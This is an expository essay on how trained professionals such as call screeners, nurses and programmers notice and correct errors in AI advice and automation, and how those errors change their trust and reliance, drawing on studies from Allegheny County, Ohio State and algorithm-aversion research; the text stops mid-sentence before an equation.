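# How Expert Users Restore Control After AI Systems Fail

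## Expert users, automated advice and visible errors

In a statement disputing press reports, Amazon said an outage occurred after an engineer in its online retail business followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company added that AI-written code had played no part, and that its own systems had let one team's mistake spread further than it should have.

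Like that engineer, many nurses, emergency call handlers, transport planners and programmers now share their tasks with AI systems that give advice or take actions, sometimes wrongly. When they discover an error, they have to decide how to handle the current case and how to use the system afterwards. Their employers may also change the rules.

An expert user is someone who is trained to do the task without the AI system and is responsible for the result. Her training lets her check the system's work. A visible error is a wrong output or action that the user notices or is told about. Many errors never become visible, because nothing bad happens or because nobody traces the harm back to the error. An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Renegotiation is a change, after an error, in who decides, who checks and what the system may do without being asked. For example,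 a ward might start requiring a second nurse to confirm the system's doses, or a programmer might stop letting a coding tool delete files.

Most laboratory evidence comes from people who are not experts in this sense. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when they should have, and 20 used lay people or crowd workers. Someone doing an unfamiliar task online for a small fee has no professional knowledge to draw on and does not risk losing a licence. These results may also apply to nurses or engineers, but that needs to be shown.

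### Trust and reliance

Trust is the user's belief that the system will do well in a given situation, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behavior in which the user follows the system's advice or lets it act.

A trust questionnaire might not predict whether operators rely on a system. Lee and See explained why in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review whose definition of trust later studies still use. They described trust as an attitude shaped by beliefs about the system. Trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, but the operator acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure and the operator's confidence in her own skill all affect whether trust leads to reliance. For example, an operator can trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

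Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested the link between trust and reliance on automation in 17 US Army aviators. Each aviator flew four five-minute trials on a simulator that required four tasks at once, all of which could be automated. The automation was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% in others. Neither the aviators' trust scores nor the automation's actual reliability predicted how long they left it running. They handed over target tracking and resource management more readily than communications. Aviators who felt busier more often accepted a prompt to switch the automation on.

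A study of seventeen people could easily miss a modest link, but the wider literature has similar findings. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed earlier experiments and found that the correlation between trust and reliance across people was quite low on average. When experimenters made a system more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as actual use.

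Programmers show the same split on a larger scale. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported rising use and falling trust in a survey of more than 49,000 developers. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, 84% used AI tools or planned to, while 46% did not trust the tools' accuracy. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% used or planned to use tools whose accuracy they did not trust.

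*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews with students who relied heavily on AI despite having little trust in it. They said they distrusted it because it invented facts and was weak at mathematics, but they used it in part because it was socially easier to approach than a human expert. Professionals will have different reasons for using a system they distrust, such as a deadline or an employer who has bought the licences, but their opinion of the system and their use of it similarly depend on different things.

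A fall in trust scores after a visible error does not establish that users changed their behavior, let alone improved it. Raees and Papangelis point out that a user can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with her.

### Errors in advice and errors in action

The damage an error does depends partly on how much of the job the system automates. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In an ambulance control room, for instance, software might transcribe the call, estimate the chance that the caller is describing a cardiac arrest, recommend sending an ambulance, or send one.

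In the Amazon case, the tool made a recommendation and the engineer acted on it. The error was in the information, at the first stage, and the resulting recommendation looked to the engineer like any other advice.

Wrong advice has no effect until somebody follows it, so an expert who spots it in time can reject it and lose only a minute or two. When a system takes a wrong action, the expert may find that a file is already gone or an ambulance is already heading for the wrong street. The expert then has to stop the system, work out what it did and reverse the damage, which may be impossible. Agents create this problem because they are AI systems that carry out actions, such as editing files or running commands.

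Unlike advice, which has no effect if the expert ignores it, an automated agent also keeps acting when she does nothing. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

### What automation leaves to people

Stepping in also takes skill, which people can lose by working with automation. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about industrial plant operators in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, including the abnormal situations that the automatic system cannot handle. Operators must then deal with the hardest cases after losing the routine work that used to keep them in practice.

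Bainbridge described how operators who monitor an automatic system lose manual skill, knowledge of the plant, and a feel for the current state of the process. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while one who has spent her time monitoring may make it oscillate around the target and then struggle to tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged. Knowledge of the plant fades because people recall best what they use often. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but someone who must take over suddenly from an automatic system has no time to do this.

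Watching the system does not solve the problem, because even highly motivated people, Bainbridge noted, cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic controller can also mask a failure by compensating for it, so that operators do not see the trend until it is beyond control. Some operators seem to have responded by taking over from the automation. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, they switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

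Bainbridge extended the argument from controlling chemical processes to following computer advice, though it is unclear how much of it applies to a nurse or a programmer. People who follow a computer's instructions react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and they get no practice in working them out. The paper is based on earlier studies and plant experience, so it gives no rate at which expertise decays. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* later looked at case studies from three domains and concluded that the ironies Bainbridge described remained, even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

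Better systems do not remove the difficulty of handling errors and may increase it, because experts have less recent practice when errors are rare. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems might therefore need the greatest investment in training.

### Counting the results

For any single piece of advice, the system is right or wrong and the expert follows it or overrides it. That gives four outcomes.

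| | Expert follows | Expert overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | Correct result | Underreliance |
| **System wrong** | Overreliance | Error caught |

Overreliance, which researchers also call automation bias, means following the system when it is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting the system when it is right. One form is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use advice because it comes from an algorithm.

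The table simplifies in two ways. First, it counts the expert as following the system even when she would have reached the same answer alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) deals with this by recording the user's own answer before showing the advice. Reliance can then be measured in the cases where the two disagree, by checking whether users who were right kept their answer when the system was wrong, and whether users who were wrong switched when the system was right. An employer that records only final decisions cannot check either.

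Counting advice only as followed or overridden is also a simplification, because real decisions often have more than two options and people can follow advice in part. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) arranged treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on a grid of fluid volume against vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Some participants received recommended treatments from an AI. Whether they moved to a neighbouring square depended on the quality of the advice, and this partial following helped their decisions.

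In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting a wrong answer always produces the right one. Suppose an expert handles 100 such cases with a system that is right in 85 of them. She follows 80 of the 85 right answers and overrides 6 of the 15 wrong ones, so 86 cases end correctly, one more than if she had accepted every answer. Then she sees the system make a bad mistake and becomes warier. In the next 100 cases, the system is again right in 85, but she follows only 65 of the right answers and overrides 10 of the wrong ones, so 75 cases end correctly.

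| | Before the visible error | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 85) | 80 | 65 |
| Right answers overridden | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong answers overridden (of 15) | 6 | 10 |
| Wrong answers followed | 9 | 5 |
| **Correct results (of 100)** | **86** | **75** |

She catches more errors than before, but the overall result is 11 cases worse. She would now do better by accepting all of the system's recommendations.

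*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes the loss from following a system too often or too seldom from the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. A rough version of that distinction applies here. Before the error, the expert overrode 11 answers. She would have scored 96 if all 11 had been wrong, but poor selection lowered her score by 10. After the error, she overrode 30 answers, although only 15 of the system's answers were wrong. Even with perfect selection she would have scored 85, and she again scored 10 lower. The loss from poor selection was therefore unchanged, and the whole decline came from overriding too often.

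However, joint accuracy depends on which AI answers experts override, as well as how often they do so. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) models joint accuracy as a range for each rate of following the AI. In its example, 30 overrides could produce anything from 55 to 85 correct results, depending on which answers the expert rejects. A manager who knows only that overrides have increased therefore knows little about whether accuracy has improved.

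This comparison treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but often they aren't. After the visible error, users accept 4 fewer wrong answers and reject 15 more right ones. This is a net benefit if accepting a wrong answer does more than 3.75 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A ratio that high is easy to believe in an ambulance control room, where the system's typical error might be a missed cardiac arrest and the typical needless override might send an ambulance nobody needed. It is harder to believe in many other jobs.

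The expert in the example would probably feel more in control, because she now catches 10 errors instead of 6 and remembers catching them. Many of the 20 right answers she rejected may never come back to her as mistakes. A report to her employer that listed only the errors caught would also show an improvement. Any change that people make after an error, whether a stricter checking habit or a new rule about what the system may do, should be judged by the joint result of expert and system, because it may feel safer without improving that result.

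## How experts detect that the advice is wrong

An expert who overrides wrong advice needs a reason to prefer another answer, such as a caller's remark, an entry in a patient's record or her memory of similar cases. Two studies of people who saw wrong risk scores found nearly opposite results. When a fault lowered the scores of high-risk cases, child-welfare call workers in Pennsylvania still investigated most of those cases. Nurses and nursing students in Ohio followed misleading predictions even though the patient's data was on the screen. The most plausible explanation is that the call workers had evidence the tool had never processed and were used to judging cases without a score, but neither study tested this directly.

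### A risk score with faulty inputs

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reporting child abuse and neglect. A call worker decides whether each report, which the county calls a referral, warrants an investigation. She knows what the caller said, and she can look up county records on the child and the adults involved, including criminal history and past contact with child welfare. The records hold hundreds of items, too many to use systematically on every call. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that condenses them into a single score.

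The Allegheny Family Screening Tool combines two statistical models. One estimates the chance that a child will be placed outside the home, and the other estimates the chance that the child will be referred again. The tool converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20, with each step covering a twentieth of cases. It scores every child in the referral and displays only the highest score. If one child scores 6 and 9 and a sibling scores 12 and 17, the worker sees 17.

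When any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool also labels the referral a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, a worker can decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool's database queries sometimes returned zeros instead of a family's details, so part of the family's history was missing from the calculation. The records were intact, and workers could still open them.

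De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study how workers respond to wrong scores, which nobody could ethically test by experiment on real reports of child abuse. For each referral, they compared the score on the worker's screen with a corrected score, obtained by recalculating the inputs afterwards. They excluded calls that the law requires the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, because workers had no choice in those cases. That left 11,802 referrals.

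The workers did use the tool. Before the launch, they investigated 58% of referrals whose corrected score met the mandatory threshold, and after it they investigated 71%. The overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%, probably because the county investigates as many cases as it has staff for.

Workers still used their own judgment. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose corrected score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They could not have told these referrals apart from the displayed score. The home visits supported their choices, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

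Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all referrals that the tool labelled mandatory and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. Below the top range of scores, they showed no clear tendency to investigate less often when the displayed score overstated the risk.

### What the call workers' corrections establish

The 57% figure rests on very few cases. A longer paper by the same researchers, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), analysed 12,680 referrals from before the launch and 10,946 from after it. Only 41 of the later referrals were wrongly labelled. With so few cases, a rate of 57% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, so the true rate could easily be 66%.

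Their regression analysis even suggested the opposite. Workers seemed more likely to investigate a wrongly labelled referral than a similar one without the label, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services for the family. Neither result met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, but they took the two together as a hint of overreliance. The label may have had this effect because closing such a case meant asking a supervisor.

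The evidence is much stronger for scores that were too low. According to the counts in the 2022 paper, 2,849 referrals should have carried the mandatory label, and the fault removed it from 1,958 of them. Workers investigated the referrals that lost the label about as often as those that kept it. Most of the referrals that lost it still had fairly high displayed scores, so the information workers saw was not completely false.

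Another result in the paper makes the corrections harder to interpret. Fogliato and colleagues compared referrals with the same corrected score, adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. If workers had only been correcting for the error, they would have treated the two groups alike. The families whose scores were too low probably differed in ways that the corrected score did not capture.

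That is likely because the error mostly affected families with a recorded history. Replacing an entry with zero changes nothing if the entry was already zero. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about the case. A worker who hears an alarming call and then sees a long case history may well order an investigation regardless of the score.

The study therefore shows that workers often reached a better answer than the displayed score suggested, but not that they recognised the score as wrong. A worker who gave the score a little weight and the file a lot would produce the same figures without suspecting a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought workers might have discovered the problem if the tool had displayed its inputs, but they describe no worker who discovered it.

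Some workers doubted the tool in general. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes a study in which Allegheny's call screeners, who had received little information about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable because it behaved in unexpected ways. They turned learning more about it into a collaborative game. Nobody has established whether the missing data caused any of the unexpected behavior. The Allegheny figures are evidence that experts can correct individual cases, but they do not establish whether the workers' trust in the tool changed.

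### Nurses who saw misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, controlled how wrong the advice was, using a method they call joint activity testing. In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo describe it as measuring how well people and a machine perform together as the task gets harder. The aim is to predict how people and machine will cope with untested situations.

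Their largest experiment appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 as *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, according to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025). The participants were 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

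Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the four conditions. Participants worked with no AI help, with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, with AI annotations that marked relevant data, or with both. In every condition they could see the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results.

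*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

A loss of more than 100% is possible because the researchers measured how well the ratings separated emergencies from other patients. Suppose participants without AI give emergencies an average of 7 and other patients an average of 4, a gap of 3 points. An improvement of 60% widens the gap to 4.8 points. A loss of 100% reduces the 3-point gap to zero, so the ratings no longer distinguish the two groups, and a loss of 120% means emergencies get lower average ratings than other patients.

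The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that nurses handled easily on their own, and the nurses got these cases wrong when shown its misleading predictions. The difficulty of the cases therefore does not explain the errors. Further analysis suggested that the nurses could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers think the prediction changed how nurses assessed the patient, and do not attribute the errors to laziness or a conscious decision to leave the judgement to the AI.

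This is strong evidence about the effect of misleading predictions, because the same kinds of case appeared with and without AI help, but it is weaker evidence about expert users. Only 12 of the 462 participants were licensed nurses, and most students are still learning to do the task without the system. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience. The researchers also argue from wider studies that years of experience do not reliably predict who recovers from AI mistakes, but 12 nurses are too few to show whether this is true for this task.

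### Where the two settings differ

The Allegheny and Ohio studies differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot identify a single cause.

| | Allegheny call workers | Ohio nursing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | Working call screeners | 450 students and 12 licensed nurses |
| **Evidence besides the advice** | The call and the county's records | A display of vital signs, laboratory results and demographics |
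| **Practice without the tool** | Many had screened calls before it existed | Varying amounts of clinical training |
| **Errors** | Mostly small, from an accidental fault | Varied by the researchers, up to badly misleading |
| **Form of the advice** | A number from 1 to 20, sometimes with a label | A percentage with a solid red bar, annotations or both |
| **Consequences** | A real child | A historical case |

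The nursing experiment isolates the effects of prediction accuracy and of the annotations. The rest of the table lists possible explanations, and other studies help judge some of them.

The size of the errors usually gets too little attention. A call worker who saw a 14 instead of a 17 had a slightly misleading number, while a nurse who saw a low probability for a patient in serious danger had advice that pointed the wrong way. Call workers might have done worse with advice that bad. In the 2020 study, they investigated families above the mandatory threshold at about the same rate even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. This suggests they might have coped, but the fault seldom produced errors that large.

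### Evidence that does not share the system's error

Evidence can expose an error only if it does not contain the same error. In Allegheny, the database query failed, but the records it was supposed to fetch were still correct. A worker who opened the file saw the history that the tool had missed, and she also had information from the call, which the tool did not use. De-Arteaga and colleagues regard this access as a key reason for their results, but they could not test that explanation because every worker had access.

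The tool in the Amazon case had drawn its advice from an outdated wiki, so checking the advice against that wiki would only have made it seem correct. The engineer would have needed a different source to detect the mistake.

The participants in the nursing experiment had the patient's data but could not see the patient. On a ward, a nurse can notice that a patient is confused, pale or breathing differently from an hour ago. *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such impressions carry information that electronic records may lack. Nurses on four hospital units rated their worry about each patient on a five-point scale at the start of a shift and whenever it changed. Across 31,159 patient-shifts, these ratings predicted which patients would deteriorate within 24 hours.

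*Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* provides similar evidence. Nurses in the study called emergency teams to patients both with and without abnormal vital signs. When worry was the only reason for the call, the patient was 57% less likely to go to intensive care. The paper attributes this to early action by the nurses, although some of those patients may have been less ill.

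*Examining the Role of AI in Changing the Role of Nurses* describes a specialised team of nurses at Yale New Haven Hospital who receive a phone alert when a score called the Rothman Index suggests that a patient is getting worse. They then check the warning themselves by reading the record, examining the patient if necessary and talking to the nurses on the ward. The index depends on assessments that ward nurses enter in the record. If one of those assessments is out of date, reading the record may not reveal the problem, but examining the patient could.

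A randomised trial in child protection gives some support to the idea that experts do well when they have information the system lacks. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which families to investigate. The county's tool gave a score from 1 to 20, based mostly on a family's past contact with the authorities. It had no access to the current allegation, but the team heard the full account of the call before anyone looked up the score.

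The researchers randomly chose the families whose scores the teams could see. Among the 4,681 children in the trial, those whose teams had access to scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams achieved this by getting better at picking out the children who needed a visit, without investigating more families or favoring those with high scores.

When teams could not see the score, the children they left uninvestigated despite the highest score, 20, went on to suffer harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. When teams could see the score, harm to such children was about 0.1 standard deviations above the average. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that teams who saw a high score and went against it usually had good reason to.

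Discussion notes offer a possible explanation. Teams that could see the score discussed custody, siblings and how the new report compared with the family's past more often. The score seems to have led them to consider information it did not contain. In the nursing experiment, by contrast, the prediction appears to have drawn attention away from the data beside it. The Colorado trial still cannot show what experts do with wrong advice, because Grimon and Mills never showed teams deliberately wrong scores, and all the teams heard the call.

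### Practice and time

Evidence helps only people who can interpret it. Many Allegheny workers knew how to read the raw records because they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the launch would do as well. Bainbridge's argument about fading skills gives a reason to doubt they would, but the Allegheny study did not compare the two groups.

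*Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025) illustrates how people struggle to override wrong AI advice when they have little ability to judge the task alone. Participants had to accept or reject a computer's alignment of two-dimensional and three-dimensional medical images. Without AI advice, they were right 55% of the time, close to chance. AI advice raised their accuracy to 71% because the AI was usually right.

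Even people who form their own judgement first may fail to recognise an AI's errors. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), sleep scorers marked brief awakenings in recordings by hand and could then revise their marks after seeing the AI's suggestions. On average, the revisions did not improve their results, and the scorers could not reliably tell the AI's correct marks from its incorrect ones.

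This result complicates the case for independent practice. Scoring by hand first gave each person an answer to compare with the AI's, but a disagreement does not show which answer is wrong. The scorers had no other source to check, whereas a call worker who disagrees with a score can go back to the file.

Having time to examine a case probably matters too. De-Arteaga and colleagues include it in their explanation but did not measure how long workers spent on each file. In the Colorado trial, the benefits came mostly from complicated referrals, including those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. But teams talk longer about difficult cases, so this does not show whether more time would improve the decision in a given case.

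### Explanations and highlighted data

In the nursing experiment, adding annotations to the patient's data made no significant difference when participants also saw the prediction. The annotations tested a version of what designers often hope explanations will do, which is expose bad advice by letting the expert see that the reasons for a prediction do not support it. In the university's account of the study, Rayo said that the prediction, displayed as a solid red bar, overwhelmed whatever effect the annotations had.

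When participants saw annotations without a prediction, good annotations still helped and misleading ones still did harm, but the effects were smaller. Misleading annotations may do harm because highlighting some of the data makes the rest easier to miss. For example, a nurse may spend less time on a slow rise in heart rate if the system marks a normal blood pressure and leaves the heart rate unmarked.

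Explanations can also make users more confident without making them more accurate. In the image-alignment study, participants rated the AI as more trustworthy and helpful when it gave explanations, but their accuracy was 68% with explanations and 71% without. Explanations helped modestly with some kinds of error, but not enough to improve overall accuracy.

The sleep study offers slightly more support for explanations. Scorers were more inclined to reconsider their own marks when the AI gave reasons, but reconsidering did not make them good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

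If the Allegheny tool had explained its scores, a worker who saw "previous referrals: 0" next to a family she knew well could have spotted the fault at once. Another worker might have accepted the zero and never opened the file, as Fogliato and colleagues point out. Workers seem more likely to catch the fault if the tool displays each input with a link to the original record, but none of these experiments tested that design.

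### Designing for detection

The Allegheny results support giving the person who decides easy access to the source data. This proposal is reasonable but untested, since nobody withheld the records from some workers to see whether they made more mistakes. The nursing experiment shows that displaying data next to a prediction is not enough. An employer should ask which errors the available evidence could reveal. A link to the database can reveal a failed query but not a wrong entry. To find a wrong entry, the expert may need to phone someone or visit the patient.

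The order of the information may also matter. The Colorado teams heard the allegation before they saw the score, which gave them a chance to form their own view, but their trial did not vary the order. Fogliato and colleagues note that experiments asking users to decide before they see the advice have had mixed results. The sleep study is another reason not to expect too much from this change alone.

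Testing experts and systems together on advice known to be wrong has stronger support. Morey, Rayo and Woods recommend testing with strong, mediocre and poor predictions and reporting the results separately. An average can hide the harm from poor predictions. The midpoints of the researchers' ranges are a 60% gain with very good predictions and a 108% loss with very misleading ones. By a rough calculation, if nine predictions in ten are very good and the tenth is very misleading, average performance still improves by about 43%. A hospital that looked only at the average would approve the system without learning that its nurses could no longer recognise emergencies in a tenth of cases.

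A small trial on ordinary cases might not reveal the problem. If a system is right nine times in ten, ten randomly chosen cases have about a one-in-three chance of containing no errors. Testers therefore have to select or create cases that the system gets wrong.

Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) also argue, in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, that testing has concentrated on how well the technology performs and neglected how operators work with it. The Ohio researchers have a stake in their method, which Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* presents as a technology for high-stakes industries. They acknowledge in AI Frontiers that it is slow, expensive and requires expertise. They also report that every test has revealed significant weaknesses and that organisations have used the results to decide whether to accept a system, reject it or invest further.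 This shows that the tests are useful for finding problems, but not that organisations which run them go on to have fewer accidents.

They also warn against simply patching each failure that a test finds, because no set of tests covers everything and a patch can introduce new faults. They would rather use the test results to help professionals recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted.

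For a tool like Allegheny's, a county could take past referrals with known outcomes, delete part of each family's history from the tool's inputs and ask workers to decide which families to investigate. Half the workers could see the full records and half only the call and the score. This would test directly whether the records help workers catch wrong scores. Including workers hired after the tool's launch would also show whether people who have always screened calls with a score can still correct a wrong one.

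## How an error changes trust and use

An expert who has caught a wrong answer still has to decide how much to rely on the next one. In the best-known experiment on this question, three-quarters of the people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes bet against it, even though it forecast better than they did. The participants were young adults in a university laboratory who were new to the task. By contrast, nurses and physicians in an experiment published in October 2026 accepted half of the wrong recommendations from a system that was wrong more often than right.

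The contrast probably arises partly because the laboratory participants had to accept all of the algorithm's forecasts or none, while the clinicians judged one recommendation at a time.

### Betting against the better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. In three of them, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They read details of real past applicants, such as test scores, work experience and interview quality, and predicted how successful each had been compared with classmates. The model used the same information.

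Study 1 had 361 participants in four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answer after each. Another saw the model's forecasts and the right answers, a third saw both their own forecasts and the model's, and the last skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants. Each forecast within five percentiles of the right answer earned a dollar.

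Collins, in *An example data analysis*, reanalysed the data and gives the number in each group who chose the model.

| What participants saw in practice | Chose the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 | 65% |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 | 63% |
| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 | 26% |
| Both | 21 of 90 | 23% |

Seeing their own mistakes hardly affected whether people chose a model's forecasts over their own, but seeing the model's mistakes reduced the share who chose the model from almost two-thirds to about a quarter. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own.

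Study 4 repeated the procedure with 354 people who chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in Study 1. Studies 3a and 3b were run online, with 410 and 1,036 participants who instead ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. People's average error on this task was 90% to 97% larger than the model's, compared with 15% to 29% larger in the admissions task.

In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model perform chose it less often. In Study 1, people who had seen both forecasters were 41 percentage points less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform. The same gap was about 24 points in Study 4, 13 in Study 3a and 16 in Study 3b, based on a rough calculation from the published test statistics. The drop may have been smaller in the airline task (Studies 3a and 3b) because the model had a bigger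 lead there, but the participants and the payment rules also differed. Dietvorst and colleagues ran Study 3b as a larger replication because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results.

Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. Even those who saw it do better chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in Study 3a that difference could have been due to chance.

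### What the participants learned correctly

Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable. In Study 1, people without practice guessed that the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, while people who had seen only the model's forecasts guessed 28%. The true figure, judging by the bonuses, was about 18%, so seeing the forecasts had made people's estimates more accurate. In Study 3b, the model ranked 6 of the 50 states perfectly, whereas people without practice expected 30 and people who had watched it expected about 15.

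*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) also gives inflated expectations as a possible reason why people rely less on algorithms after seeing them err. An employer could try to prevent this disappointment by telling staff the system's real error rate before they start using it, but Dietvorst and colleagues did not test this. They observed that people are more willing to use algorithms whose errors they never see. Hiding errors from experts to encourage use would be a poor approach, because it would keep them from correcting those errors.

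The participants' main mistake was overestimating their own accuracy. Their forecasts came within five percentiles of the actual result only about 14% of the time. Those who had watched only the model had seen evidence of its limits but not of their own, and they guessed that their forecasts would come that close 33% of the time, so it made sense for them to bet on themselves.

The choices of people who had seen both forecasters are harder to explain. They guessed 37% for the model and 32% for themselves, yet 77% of them bet on themselves. Across all five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. A model apparently has to look clearly better before most people will let it decide. Showing users a case-by-case comparison with the system has therefore been tested, and it did not restore use here.

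People may also interpret the same error differently depending on whether a person or an algorithm made it. Participants thought that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist at Berkeley, suggested in WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015) that people who think an algorithm follows a simple, fixed rule could take an error as a sign that the rule is bad, while expecting a person to do better next time. That inference would make sense if people improved, but in Study 2, where all 206 participants saw both forecasters, the participants' average error fell only from 29.1 percentiles in practice to 28.6 when they were forecasting for money.

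Lombrozo also doubted that "aversion" was the right word, since someone can prefer one option without disliking the other. Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti later explained the preference for human forecasters differently. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, they argue that people accept a higher risk of very bad forecasts in return for a better chance of very good ones, and that human forecasters seem to offer this trade-off. Their explanation does not fit the 2015 results well, because participants in Study 3b thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast.

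### People who have not seen an error

In Study 1 of the 2015 paper, almost two-thirds of the participants who had not seen the model perform chose it over their own judgment. The paper therefore does not show that people dislike algorithms in general, though other researchers often cite it as evidence that they do.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) studied how people treat an algorithm's advice before they know how well it performs. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then gave a final answer. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice, called the weight on advice. Someone who first guesses that a man weighs 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 160 has moved halfway, so the weight on advice is 50%.

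All participants in an experiment received the same advice, but the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. When guessing a man's weight from a photograph, participants gave the advice an average weighting of 45% if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought it came from people. The figures were 37% and 21% for predicting a song's place in the charts, and 38% and 26% for predicting whether one person would find another attractive. Researchers who tried to predict the attraction result expected participants to prefer human advice.

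Logg and colleagues also reran part of Dietvorst's airline study with only people who had seen no forecasts. Of these, 88% chose the model's forecasts over another participant's, and 66% chose them over their own. Lay people in these experiments were therefore fairly willing to use an algorithm until they saw it fail, though less so when the alternative was their own judgement.

Logg's last experiment compared 70 people working in US national security with 301 online participants on four forecasting questions, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The online participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals heavily discounted both from the start. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the online participants.

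*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites this paper, among others, for the claim that algorithm aversion is often stronger among experts in a field. But the professionals discounted human advice too, so they may have been confident in their own views. The accuracy result also rests on just three forecasts. In one of them, the advice put the chance of an event that happened at 12%, so ignoring it would have done no harm. And because the professionals never saw the algorithm make a mistake, the experiment doesn't show how they would have reacted to one.

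A newer comparison, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), found no difference between a professional group and the public. Participants from the US military academy at West Point failed to follow correct algorithmic advice 44.4% of the time, and members of the general public 45.1% of the time. The paper notes that this measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. Researchers have to measure both to tell them apart.

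### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated plant

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray measured trust and use while people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could set each of two pumps and a heater to automatic or manual control. In the first experiment, they completed 50 trials over three days after some training. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that a pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40.

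The operators rated their trust repeatedly, which allowed Lee and Moray to model it as a quantity that changes over time. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) gives the basic form of their equation:

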